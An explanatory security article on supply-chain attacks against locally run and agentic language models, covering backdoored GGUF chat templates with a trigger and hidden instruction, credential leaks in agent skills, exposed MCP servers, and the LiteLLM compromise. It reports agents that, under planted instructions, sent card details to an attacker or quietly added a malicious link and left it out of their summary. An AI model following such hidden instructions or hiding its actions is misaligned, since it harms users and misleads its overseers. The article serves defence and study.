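A developer can run a model on her own machine to avoid sending confidential documents to a stranger's server. But the model file often comes from a stranger too, and it usually contains a chat template, a small program that formats every prompt before it reaches the model.

### How a model reaches its users

Companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The weights are the billions of numbers a model learned during training. At 16 bits per number, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes, which is too much for many laptops. Volunteers therefore quantise the models, which means storing each number less precisely. At 4 bits per number, the same model takes up about 4 gigabytes.

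Most volunteers publish the result as a GGUF file, which packs everything needed to run the model into one download. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the largest public catalogue of open models, held about 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026. The original developers made few of these files, so users have to trust whoever repackaged the model.

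A GGUF file holds a model's weights, its settings and nearly always a chat template. Programs such as llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio load the file and apply the template automatically. The template turns the application's list of messages into the one continuous text that the model reads. When the bookkeeper asks for an invoice total, the template writes out the agent's standing instructions, the list of tools and her request, and adds markers that show where each part begins and who it comes from. Developers train their models on different markers, and a good model can perform badly with the wrong ones.

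Most templates are written in Jinja2, which has loops and conditions. The template for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF*. Conditions have ordinary uses, such as including instructions about tools only when the agent has tools. An agent runs the template on the conversation so far before every request to the model.

### Code, weights and templates

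Some model files, such as those in Python's pickle format, can contain commands that run when a program loads them. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a related trick that the security company JFrog found on 24 November. A fake model's settings pointed to the attacker's Python files, so anyone who loaded it with permission to run the model's own code would have started a program that steals credentials. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

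Users can reduce this risk by leaving that loader option off and choosing formats that store only data, such as Safetensors. Hugging Face also scans uploads for harmful code, although it notes in *Third-party scanner* that code inside model weights is not always malicious. GGUF files had a similar weakness until 2024 because a popular Python library for running them let a template execute commands on the user's machine. The library's developers fixed this by restricting what templates can do.

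An attacker can also alter a model's weights, training it to behave normally until it receives a certain input and then, for instance, to write insecure code. Nobody can reliably find such behaviour by examining the weights. Checking a volunteer's quantised file against the original file's hash doesn't work either, because quantising changes the weights even when the volunteer is honest. A careful user can instead download the original developer's weights and quantise them herself.

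Altering a template takes much less effort than retraining a model. The attacker downloads a popular model, edits the template with ordinary tools and republishes the file. The restrictions introduced in 2024 don't stop this attack, because the altered template doesn't run commands and only adds text to the prompt, as templates normally do.

### The same weights with a conditional instruction

The AI security company Pillar Security described this attack in July 2025 and demonstrated it on one model. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar, and Omer Hofman of Fujitsu then set out to test whether it worked more widely (Fogel, 2026, *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*).

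Their study treats a model file as a pair (θ, T), where θ stands for the weights and T for the template. T takes a conversation m and returns the text that the model reads. The attacker keeps θ and replaces T with an altered template T′, which contains a trigger τ (a phrase to look for) and a hidden instruction π:

- If the user's latest message contains τ, T′(m) is T(m) with π added at the front.
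- Otherwise, T′(m) = T(m).

Suppose the bookkeeper's model has such a template, and the trigger is a phrase that bookkeepers often type. Her agent works normally unless she types the phrase. When she does, the template adds an instruction to send a copy of her files to a stranger. It places this instruction above those from her own software and labels it as a system message, which developers train models to treat as most authoritative. The attacker doesn't have to do anything at that moment or know about her.

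The model's weights are unchanged, and without the trigger phrase, the altered template gives them exactly the same text as the original would. Someone could test the model for weeks and find nothing unusual unless a test happened to contain the phrase.

### What happened to factual answers

Fogel and colleagues tested each model with the original and the altered template, both with and without the trigger. These four conditions let them separate the effect of the altered template from that of the trigger, which is part of the user's message and can change a model's answer even without an attack.

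They asked 500 factual questions in each condition. The hidden instruction told the model to give answers that were wrong but plausible. These are the shares of correct answers for three of the models:

| Model | Original template, no trigger | Original template, trigger | Altered template, no trigger | Altered template, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 95.0% | 95.8% | 7.2% |
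| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 94.6% | 92.2% | 9.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.8% | 88.6% | 86.0% | 2.6% |

Neither the trigger phrase nor the altered template had much effect by itself, but together they cut average accuracy across all 18 models from 89.6 percent to 14.8 percent. The wrong answers were fluent. For example, one model had correctly answered that Nikola Tesla's father planned for him to join the priesthood, but with both in place it replied that he was to be a doctor.

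The low scores reflect how closely the models followed the hidden instruction, not a lack of knowledge. Larger models in the same family tended to follow it more often. Llama's accuracy under attack fell steadily with size, from 19.2 percent for the smallest model to 0.2 percent for the largest. There were exceptions. The smallest Qwen3 model still answered 67.6 percent of the questions correctly, and Mistral's 7B model followed the instruction far more often than its 8B model. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions well are easier to exploit, but acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link.

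In a second test, the hidden instruction was to include a link chosen by the attacker. No model did so without the attack, but under attack the models included a visible link in about 90 percent of answers on average, and disguised links somewhat less often. A link from a trusted assistant could, for example, take the bookkeeper to a fake login page for her bank.

The program used to run the model made little difference. The researchers repeated the factual test on the three models in the table with llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and accuracy under attack was between 2 and 10 percent in every case. All four programs apply the template before running the model, so it receives the same altered prompt. Another study, *BadTemplate* (2026), describes the same weakness and tests it on six open and three closed models.

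### What happened to agents

Fogel and colleagues then gave three of the models tools and ran them on two standard tests. In AgentDojo, agents do office tasks such as making payments and arranging travel, and the software checks separately whether an agent achieved the user's goal and whether it achieved the attacker's. In Agent Security Bench, each agent has one tool supplied by the attacker alongside its legitimate ones, and the hidden instruction is to prefer the attacker's tool.

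The study gives a total of 3,868 episodes, or attempts at a task. This appears to be the number for a single model, since it equals 967 tasks in four conditions, and the tables list many more runs for the three models together. The attacker succeeded in the following shares of episodes with the altered template:

| Model | AgentDojo, trigger | Agent Security Bench, no trigger | Agent Security Bench, trigger |
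|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

Without the trigger, agents met the attacker's goal in at most 0.8 percent of AgentDojo episodes. In the second test, agents sometimes chose the attacker's tool even with no hidden instruction. The trigger roughly doubled this already noticeable rate for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B, a much weaker effect than on Mistral-8B.

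Qwen3-8B writes out long reasoning before it acts, and the researchers examined this reasoning to learn why so many attacks on it failed in AgentDojo. In about 46 percent of the failures, the model focused on the user's task and ignored the hidden instruction. In 28 percent it reached its output limit before calling any tool, and in 15 percent it miscopied the attacker's account number. It rarely refused outright. When an attack succeeded, the model always acknowledged the hidden instruction in its reasoning and prioritized it.

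Fogel and colleagues conclude that the low rate is a side effect of how the model works and not a safety property. That seems right for the miscopied numbers and the unfinished reasoning. It is less clear for the largest group, where the model kept to the user's task, because doing so makes a model less dangerous whatever the reason. The comparison between models is also uneven, because the other two received an instruction with the details of the tool call already filled in. The researchers expect that filling in these details for Qwen3-8B would close much of the gap, but they report no test of this.

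The attacks in AgentDojo sometimes disrupted the user's own task. With the altered template, Mistral-8B completed that task in 32 percent of episodes without the trigger and 16 percent with it, so some users would have noticed that something was wrong. Qwen3-8B completed 58 percent of tasks with the original template and 51 percent with the altered one when the trigger was absent. The researchers treat this difference as negligible and do not explain it. The altered template can hardly be the cause, since without the trigger it should have produced the same text as the original. Random variation between runs might explain the difference, although the researchers state that repeated runs on the same hardware gave identical outputs at the settings they used.

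Two small demonstrations used real agent software. In the first, BrowserUse, a popular agent that operates a web browser, used invented card details to buy two items from a mock shop. The hidden instruction took effect when the payment form appeared. In all four trials that reached the form, the agent sent the customer's name, address and full card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual. In three other trials, which never reached the form, it sent nothing.

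The second demonstration used OpenHands, a platform for programming agents, with a model made for it. The researchers ran five trials with the trigger and five without. When the trigger was present, the agent did the work the developer requested but also inserted a link to the attacker's script in the web application, and did not mention the link in its summary. The script then ran in the browser of anyone who opened the application. In the test, it captured a token that gave access to the developer's programming environment. The attack therefore also put at risk users of the application who had never downloaded a model.

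Both agents used permissions their users had given them for legitimate work. OWASP (2026) describes a similar demonstration in which a coding agent installed an attacker-controlled package while doing an ordinary task.

All 18 models in the main study date from 2025 or earlier. Some newer models are much better at resisting poisoned tool descriptions, but that resistance may not carry over to altered chat templates, because a model can learn to distrust instructions in a tool description but is supposed to obey its system message.

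### Why filters on input do not reach the template

Many defences against prompt injection inspect or mark outside text before it enters the prompt. If the bookkeeper's agent opens an email from a stranger, a filter may remove a suspicious sentence, or the agent's software may put the email between special marks and tell the model to treat it as data. The software then passes the finished list of messages to the template, which adds the hidden instruction after the filter has run and outside the marks. The instruction also doesn't appear in the chat window, or in any log that records the messages before the template processes them.

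Marking outside text had no measurable effect on the attacks in AgentDojo. In Agent Security Bench, a similar method lowered the attacker's success rate against Mistral-8B only from 83.0 to 78.7 percent, and repeating the user's request after each tool result lowered it to 82.0 percent. A general warning to disregard other instructions lowered it to 36.2 percent, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

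All of these defences change the prompt. The researchers did not test controls on the agent's actions, such as a sandbox, a list of permitted recipients or a rule about which data may leave the machine. Such controls should still help, because they work outside the model, but they would do little against a wrong answer to a factual question, which involves no tool call.

### Comparing a template with the original

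A template is readable text, so a user can compare it with the one the model's developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and compares their hashes. If the hashes differ, the tool lists the added and removed lines. This list makes the attack's additions obvious, even though they are fewer than ten lines and easy to overlook in a long template.

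Users have to check the chat template in the downloaded file itself. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that an attacker can make a repository's web page show a clean template while the download contains a different one.

People also change templates for legitimate reasons. Companies add their own standing instructions, and volunteers adapt templates to different programs. Some changes improve safety. When Fogel and colleagues combined a protective template with a cautious system message, seven models refused an average of 73 percent of malicious requests, up from 61 percent. A strict comparison would flag that template as well as malicious ones.

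For *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson collected the chat templates of about 156,000 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026, removed duplicates, and narrowed them down to roughly 50 worth reading. When the template in a file differed from the one shown in the repository, the difference was usually stylistic or an adaptation to other software. He found no malicious templates and concluded that a mismatch is a useful signal but not evidence of bad intent.

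Someone who uses a few models can tolerate such false alarms, because reading a handful of changed lines takes minutes. They can also skip this review by setting the program to use the developer's template instead of the one in the file. Because the weights are unchanged, this removes the attack, but it also removes any useful adaptation the volunteer made.

A site with thousands of different templates needs a more selective check. The researchers suggest searching for templates that test what the user wrote and then add a system instruction. They say this would have caught the altered files in their evaluation, but warn that a skilled attacker could rewrite the template to avoid it. In November they released a scanner that combines such rules with a classifier trained on a large collection of templates. They have also proposed a way for developers to sign templates so that users could confirm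 who wrote them.

### The first reported attacks

The researchers planted every altered template in the study themselves and sent the stolen test data only to their own servers. In February 2026, Fogel said it was an open question how common tampering is outside the laboratory. An anonymous, undated audit called *Canary* reports four templates with hidden conditional instructions among more than 130,000, but one came from a repository with "test" in its name, so at least some may have been experiments.

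Düzgün (2026) provided much clearer evidence in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. On 26 November, Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models, published by two accounts. The accounts described all five as "uncensored" versions of well-known models, without the usual refusals.

One account, timdedid, published three copies of a small model for people interested in computer security. When the user's message contained a very common phrase, the chat template added a fake system instruction telling the agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has reported what it would have done.

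The other account, Mir2k, attacked people instead of agents. Its two files each contained a Windows trojan, stored in a part of the file that programs running the model don't read. The template included an instruction for the model to begin every reply with a command. A user who ran that command would have extracted and started the trojan, but loading the model alone did not run it. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), the trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and spy through the webcam.

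Mir2k uploaded the files with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on 26 November. A user who compared the template on the first day would have found nothing wrong, although the file already contained the trojan. A copy pinned that day would have kept its clean template.

The figure of more than 2,400 victims in the title of Düzgün's report counts downloads, which had reached 2,428 by 27 November. The number of infected machines is unknown, and some people downloaded the Mir2k files before the attack was active. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that neither account has a known link to an established criminal group.

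Such models seem to be rare. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports a scan of 226,310 GGUF repositories, of which about one in 45,000 was malicious. The true rate could be higher, because a scan finds only the kinds of tampering it was designed to detect.

### How Hugging Face and LM Studio responded

Fogel and colleagues reported the weakness to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later, the company replied that the issue was how it displays templates, not a vulnerability in its system. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the issue in future versions. LM Studio received the report on 20 June and replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download and deciding whether to trust them.

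To test Hugging Face's scanners, the researchers uploaded several altered models and later removed them. None of the models was flagged. The scanners look mainly for malware and code that runs when a model loads, and the altered templates contained neither. In the summary of their talk on 6 November 2026, Fogel and Hofman still described the template as the one component the site's scanners don't check.

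KIberblick points out that Hugging Face's documentation limits the antivirus scan to files under 2 gigabytes, although the company's *Malware Scanning* describes it as covering every file each time a repository changes. Many models are larger than 2 gigabytes even after compression.

After Düzgün's report, Hugging Face disabled all five repositories for breaking its content policy. By then the download count had reached 2,807, according to Faisal. On 29 November, KIberblick found one of the timdedid files still available in Ollama's catalogue, with 173 downloads, and confirmed from its hash that it was the same file.

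Hugging Face has a point that a template which adds text is working as designed, and LM Studio can't vouch for every file its users choose. But LM Studio is asking users to review a program most of them don't know exists. Both companies could show how a model's template differs from the original developer's, without blocking anyone's edits. This warning would flag many harmless changes, so it would work best if it showed the added lines and let users judge them.

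## Credentials and personal data exposed by ordinary components

Attackers made the altered chat templates and the malicious skills on ClawHub, but honest developers also publish components that leak passwords and personal data. They often write these components as if only the user would see the output, when in an agent it also goes to a model.

### The path of one API key

Suppose the bookkeeper runs OpenClaw as her agent and installs a skill, written by a volunteer, that looks up unpaid invoices in her online accounting service. The skill needs an API key for the service.

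She first enters the key in OpenClaw's settings file, which can hold it as plain text. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* recommends file permissions that keep out other users of the computer. But any program running under her account can open the file, and so can the agent if it has a tool for reading files. Anyone who obtains a backup of her laptop may get the key too. She could store a reference to the key instead, but OpenClaw warns that this protects her only if no plain-text copy remains where the agent can read it.

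When the agent starts work, OpenClaw copies the key into the environment, where programs look for such values. According to OpenClaw's *Skills config*, the key stays there for the whole agent run, so scripts from the user's other skills can probably read it too. Little inside the agent would stop them, because every stage of such a program runs with the user's full privileges (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*). A sandbox helps because a sandboxed skill doesn't inherit these values, and the user has to pass in each key deliberately.

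The skill's script then sends the key to the accounting service, as it should. But the developer added a line for testing that prints the whole request, including the key, and forgot to remove it. In an ordinary program, only the bookkeeper would see this text, in a terminal window. Here the agent's software captures it as the result of the tool call and adds it to the prompt. The model can then repeat the key in an answer or put it in another tool call, and anyone whose text reaches the model can try to extract it.

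Models do not reliably keep credentials secret. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested models with phishing messages, and every one gave away credentials. When their instructions included logging in somewhere, the models leaked credentials in 19.9 to 76.7 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 31.2 percent of these cases. Without an explicit request to log in, it leaked credentials in only 1.8 percent of cases, but it also refused 88.3 percent of legitimate requests.

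OpenClaw also saves a transcript of the conversation on the laptop. Any person or program with access to her files can read it. OpenClaw automatically removes secrets it recognises in logs and transcripts, and users can add their own patterns, but it could still miss a key in an unusual format.

Finally, the key goes to the model provider with the rest of the prompt. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes what customers send through its API within 30 days, but can keep it for up to two years if its systems flag a breach of its usage policy. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a stricter default, under which the company keeps conversation content only for certain models, so 30 days is the safer assumption. Some customers have an agreement that Anthropic will keep nothing, but since June 2026 these agreements have not covered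 its Mythos-class models.

If the bookkeeper notices the leak, she has to cancel the key with the accounting service and create a new one, because deleting the transcript won't disable any other copies of the key.

### Leaks in a sample of 17,022 skills

Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how common such mistakes are (*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, 2026). On 12 February 2026, they took a snapshot of all 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, one of the registries in Liu and colleagues' census, and drew a random sample of 17,022. They then searched the sample for suspicious handling of credentials, which narrowed it to 3,156 candidates.

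The researchers ran each candidate skill with Claude Code in an isolated container that held fake keys. They gave it an ordinary task three times, then repeated this three times with a malicious instruction hidden in material the skill would read, such as a web page. They saw suspicious behaviour in 1,427 skills and reviewed them all by hand.

They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, of which they judged 83 malicious and 437 (2.6 percent of the sample) merely careless. The careless skills leaked in four ways, and some in more than one:

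| Kind of leak | Careless skills |
|---|---|
| Printing a secret in debug messages or other output | 352 |
| Including a secret in the published files | 107 |
| Passing a secret insecurely, for example as part of a command | 77 |
| Leaving a secret in temporary or history files | 5 |

One skill for Google's office products printed the tokens that give access to the user's account. Another, for packaging Mac software, wrote a private signing key to a temporary folder that other users on the machine could usually read.

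In tests by Chen and colleagues, 200 of the 437 careless skills, or 1.2 percent of the whole sample, leaked repeatedly without any attacker. The other 237 leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs, and the researchers counted them because they leaked when the hidden instruction was present. These results are hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal use. The true number of careless skills that leak without an attacker could be higher than 200, because each test lasted at most two minutes and the source code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript.

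The researchers also found signs of AI assistance in the development history of 72 percent of the skills with published secrets, and they suggest that coding assistants spread insecure habits. This is weak evidence without a comparison, since developers may well have used AI for a similar share of the skills without published secrets.

After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6 percent of the cases in which they had published a secret. But the researchers still found the same secrets in more than 50 forks of the original repositories. The risk from these copies depends on whether the developers also cancelled the keys, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many did.

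### Why the counts differ so much

Other studies have produced figures from 12 percent of components to almost none, mainly because they counted different things:

| Source | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | MCP servers whose code could leak sensitive data | 1,317 of 10,655 (12.4%) |
| Snyk | Skills with instructions to handle secrets insecurely | 283 of 3,984 (7.1%) |
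| Chen and colleagues | Careless skills that leaked a credential in testing | 437 of 17,022 (2.6%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Skills with a secret in their own files | 34 of 3,984 (0.9%) |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | Published credentials that still worked | 12 in 238,180 skills |

Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) reports that a scan of every skill on ClawHub in early February found 283 that expose credentials or personal data, though they were not malware. One of them, buy-anything, orders products from Amazon. Its instructions tell the agent to ask for the user's card number and security code in the chat, put them in a command and, if the user agrees, save them for later purchases. The card details therefore reach the model provider and, if saved, stay in the agent's memory, where a prompt injection could later retrieve them.

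The scan looked for risky instructions, so a skill could fail even if it contained no secrets. In April, for example, Snyk flagged a skill for ClawHub's own command-line tool because it showed users how to type an access token into a command, although the token in the example was a placeholder.

In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) searched skills from three marketplaces and GitHub for published secrets and tested which ones worked. They report 12 working credentials, although their list by service adds up to 14. Most gave access to AI services such as NVIDIA's and ElevenLabs', which a thief could have used at the owner's expense. The researchers suggest they found so few because most skills are on GitHub, where developers know their code is public.

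Holzbauer and colleagues counted secrets that publishers had left in their own files, while most of Snyk's 283 skills put users' secrets at risk after installation. Buy-anything could expose the card details of everyone who uses it without adding to the count of 12. That low count is therefore reassuring for publishers, but it is little help in judging the risk to users.

A second technical difference is that Holzbauer and colleagues excluded keys that no longer worked. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on Snyk's scan, counted secrets in 34 skills, whether or not they still worked. Attackers put some of these secrets in malicious skills on purpose, for instance a password to unlock an encrypted download.

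The highest figure comes from *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which traced how sensitive values could move through the code of MCP servers into logs, error messages or tool results. If a request to the accounting service fails, for example, a server might return an error message containing the whole request, including the API key, and the agent's software would add that message to the prompt. A reviewer could easily miss the leak because nothing in the server's code sends the key to an outside address. But the researchers inferred these leaks from code alone, which can't show whether a task needed the data. A contacts tool, for instance, has to return phone numbers.

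### MCP servers open to the internet

Anyone who finds the address of a remote MCP server can use its tools if the server doesn't check who is calling.

In July 2026, the independent security researcher Padilla looked for such servers (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). Padilla gathered possible addresses from eleven sources, including public records of website certificates, package registries, MCP directories and search engines for internet-connected machines. A program then sent each address the message that opens an MCP session, and 640 different servers gave a valid reply over four rounds. Padilla ran automated security tests on 414 of them, using requests meant to reveal a weakness without taking data, and checked the most serious results by hand.

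Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8 percent) did not use OAuth, a standard system for granting limited access to an account. Many of the 380 required an API key or another kind of token, so Padilla goes too far in sometimes describing them as unauthenticated. The third round gives a better measure, since 106 of its 464 servers (23 percent) offered their tools to callers with no credential. Even this probably overstates the share among all remote servers, because the 464 excluded servers that demanded a login before answering the first message.

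An intruder could use the server's tools with whatever access the owner gave it. If the bookkeeper's company put her mail server online with no login, a stranger could read and send email from her account without having to trick a model.

Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared, from their names and parameters, to run commands on the server's machine, which could let a stranger take it over. The tests sent no harmful commands, so some of these tools may not give an attacker control. One server may also offer several such tools, so the number of machines at risk may be lower than 687.

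The evidence is firmer for 68 vulnerabilities that Padilla confirmed by hand and reported to the developers. One server's document search tool returned far more than it should have when a database command was typed into the search box. Another server would fetch any web address, including an internal one that cloud providers use to issue credentials. Padilla concluded that the credentials were within reach because the request took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. A request that timed out could also take that long, so the test showed that the server accepted a dangerous address, but not that it would have returned credentials. The developers fixed both servers.

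Padilla kept no private data and does not report that anyone had abused these servers. Of the 464 servers in the third round, 193 were gone three days later. Such short lifetimes limit how long each server is exposed, but they also make it harder to warn the owner, who may put the same flawed server online again at a new address.

### Personal data that the task doesn't need

Personal data is harder to filter than API keys because the same detail may be necessary in one tool call and unnecessary in the next. For example, an agent needs to send the user's home address to a delivery service but not to a currency converter.

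Models often send tools more personal data than the tools need. *ToolMinimize* (2026) tested three commercial models on 20 everyday requests, such as checking the weather near the user's doctor's office. A weather service needs the location but not the fact that the user has a doctor there. In 10 of the 20 cases, all three models put unnecessary personal data in their tool calls. GPT-4o did best when instructed to protect privacy, but more than a third of its calls still contained such data. Twenty requests are too few to estimate a precise rate.

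Tools contribute by returning more than the task requires. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, studied what happens when an agent passes such results to a third party. In simplified notation, they define the over-exposed data as

O = S \ (I ∪ N)

where S is the data from the first tool that the agent sends on, I is what the user intended to share, and N is anything else that the task can't do without. Suppose the bookkeeper asks her agent to email an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The file tool returns the full record, and the agent sends the date, the amount, the card number and the card's security code. She intended to share the first two and the task needed nothing more, so O contains the card number and the security code.

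Lin and colleagues tested five agents, including Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw, with the same model and tools. The agents sent excess data in 759 of 2,337 tests (32.5 percent), and in those cases about 80 percent of the fields they sent were unnecessary. The researchers wrote every request so that data would flow from one tool to an outside recipient, so this rate does not apply to everyday use. They used several language models to judge which data was necessary. In a separate check on agents built for the check, about 92 percent of the reported cases were correct.

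A developer can reduce this risk without changing the model. If the file tool returned only the date and amount, the agent would never receive the card number. But a tool that returns selected fields is less flexible and takes more work to write, so a volunteer has little reason to build one.

Holzbauer and colleagues found that ClawHub's API returned the email address linked to each publisher's GitHub account. ClawHub's website didn't show these addresses, and GitHub hides them by default.

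### Who is responsible under data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A company that uses an agent to work on its customers' records is normally the controller, even if strangers wrote most of the agent's parts. Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, the customer is the controller and Anthropic is the processor for Anthropic's commercial services.

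The volunteer's role under the GDPR depends mainly on whether she receives any data. If she only publishes a skill that runs on other people's machines, she is probably neither a controller nor a processor. If she runs a remote MCP server that handles a company's customer data, she probably becomes a processor, and the GDPR requires a contract between her and the company. She would become a controller if she used the data for her own purposes. A company that connects its agent to a hobbyist's free server without a contract could therefore break the law even if no data leaks.

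The controller must limit personal data to what the purpose requires and keep it secure. If the bookkeeper's agent emails customers' card numbers to an auditor, her company can't transfer that duty to the developer of a free skill. The company may also have to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about the leak.

This leaves the legal duty with the company, although the volunteer could often fix the mistake most easily. That seems reasonable, because the company chose the component and decided what data to give it. The company can also limit the damage from mistakes it doesn't know about, for example by giving the agent a key that can read invoices but not make payments. For agents that a team shares, OpenClaw recommends a dedicated machine with its own accounts, and no logins to anyone's personal accounts or password manager.

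## Flaws inherited from reference code and agent frameworks

A company can only take responsibility for components it knows about, but developers paste in code from examples and install packages that depend on libraries nobody on the team chose. One mistake in that code can therefore end up in many agents.

### The SQLite example server

Anthropic published a collection of small MCP servers to show developers how the protocol worked. One of them connected an agent to SQLite, a widely used database. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* reports that this server was open to SQL injection because it inserted the caller's text directly into database commands instead of using parameterised queries, the standard protection.

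Trend Micro illustrates the danger with a hypothetical support desk whose agent stores customers' tickets through the server. An attacker submits a ticket with a database command hidden in its text. The command creates a second ticket, already marked as open, that contains instructions for the agent. Because this ticket skips the queue for new tickets, it also skips any check for prompt injection there. When an engineer later asks the agent to work through the open tickets, the agent follows the instructions and emails the customer list to the attacker, using the company's mail permissions.

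In other set-ups, the injection flaw adds little risk. According to PyPI's *SQLite MCP Server*, the server also has a tool for changing data, so someone who already controls the agent can alter the database without an injection. The flaw matters most when an outsider's text reaches a query through software that would otherwise treat it as plain data.

Developers had forked the code more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it on 29 May 2025. Trend Micro concludes that the flaw now exists inside thousands of agents, which seems too strong because the number of agents running the flawed code is unknown. A fork copies the whole repository, and the archive's notice, which Glama's *MCP-Brave-Search* reproduces, lists 14 servers in it, including ones for Slack and Google Maps. Many people who forked the repository may have wanted a different server or only wanted to suggest a change. But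 the fork count also leaves out everyone who copied the file by hand or installed the finished package.

Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June 2025, about two weeks after the archiving. Anthropic replied that the repository was an archived demonstration and therefore out of scope, and that it planned no patch. This position is defensible, since Anthropic had clearly labelled the code as an example not for production use. But archiving only ends work on the original. Fork owners would normally merge a fix from the original, but without one, each owner has to find out about the flaw and fix it alone.

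A fix can exist without reaching users, as happened with a similar server for the Postgres database. The server was supposed to give agents read-only access, but Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes how a caller could escape this restriction and delete every table. A researcher first reported the problem in November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Datadog sent a patch to Anthropic on 1 April 2025 and to Zed Industries, which maintained its own fork, on 9 April. Zed released a corrected version the same day. Anthropic corrected its source code and archived the server on 29 May, but did not publish a corrected package. In August, people were still downloading the flawed package about 21,000 times a week.

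### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call models from many companies in the same way. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI under the project's name. The library had over 95 million downloads a month at the time, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026).

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its automated release process. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that this exposed a token for publishing packages. The attackers used the token to upload their own versions directly, so a developer could not have found the malicious code by reading LiteLLM's public source code.

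The malware in LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 collected login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, such as API keys for models, and sent them to the attackers. In version 1.82.7 it ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, but in 1.82.8 it ran every time Python started, including during installation. It could read anything that the person or automated system installing the package could read.

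FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains that a programming error exposed the second version by making the malware keep starting new copies of itself, so the infection was hard to miss. FutureSearch was the first to report it to PyPI.

Accounts of how long the two versions were available differ:

| Source | Time until PyPI blocked the versions | Downloads in that time |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
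| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

PyPI's figures are probably the most reliable, since it imposed the block and published a timeline of the reports that led to it. The difference matters to anyone who installed LiteLLM an hour after the upload and wants to know whether to replace their keys. LiteLLM errs on the safe side by telling people to check if they installed an unpinned copy at any time from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) says PyPI had deleted both versions by 16:00.

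Downloads are a better guide to the number of victims here than on ClawHub, because installing version 1.82.8 was enough to run the malware. But as on ClawHub, they are not a count of victims, partly because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

Many people got LiteLLM without choosing it, because other packages they installed depended on it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on it directly, and the version rules of 2,054 of them (88 percent) allowed the malicious versions. LM Market Cap's *LiteLLM PyPI Supply Chain Attack* (2026) names the agent frameworks DSPy and CrewAI among the affected projects, and Rotifer's *LiteLLM Was Poisoned* also lists Open Interpreter, an agent that runs code on the user's computer. "Affected" here means that someone who installed one of these projects that morning could have received the malware with it if the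 project's version rules allowed it, not that attackers altered the project itself.

Pinning dependencies to fixed versions protected people who had done it before the attack. LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made package of the whole application) was unaffected for this reason. Checking a download against the hash on PyPI would not have helped, because that hash matched the file the attackers had uploaded. A hash check would have stopped the installation only if the hash had been recorded from an earlier, clean version.

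### Visual builders and their add-ons

Visual builders such as Langflow let people assemble agents without writing much code. Users connect boxes on a screen, each of which does one job, such as reading a file or calling a model. Users can edit the code in each box, so the builder has to be able to run code that people send to it. The builder also tends to hold the API keys for every service the agents use.

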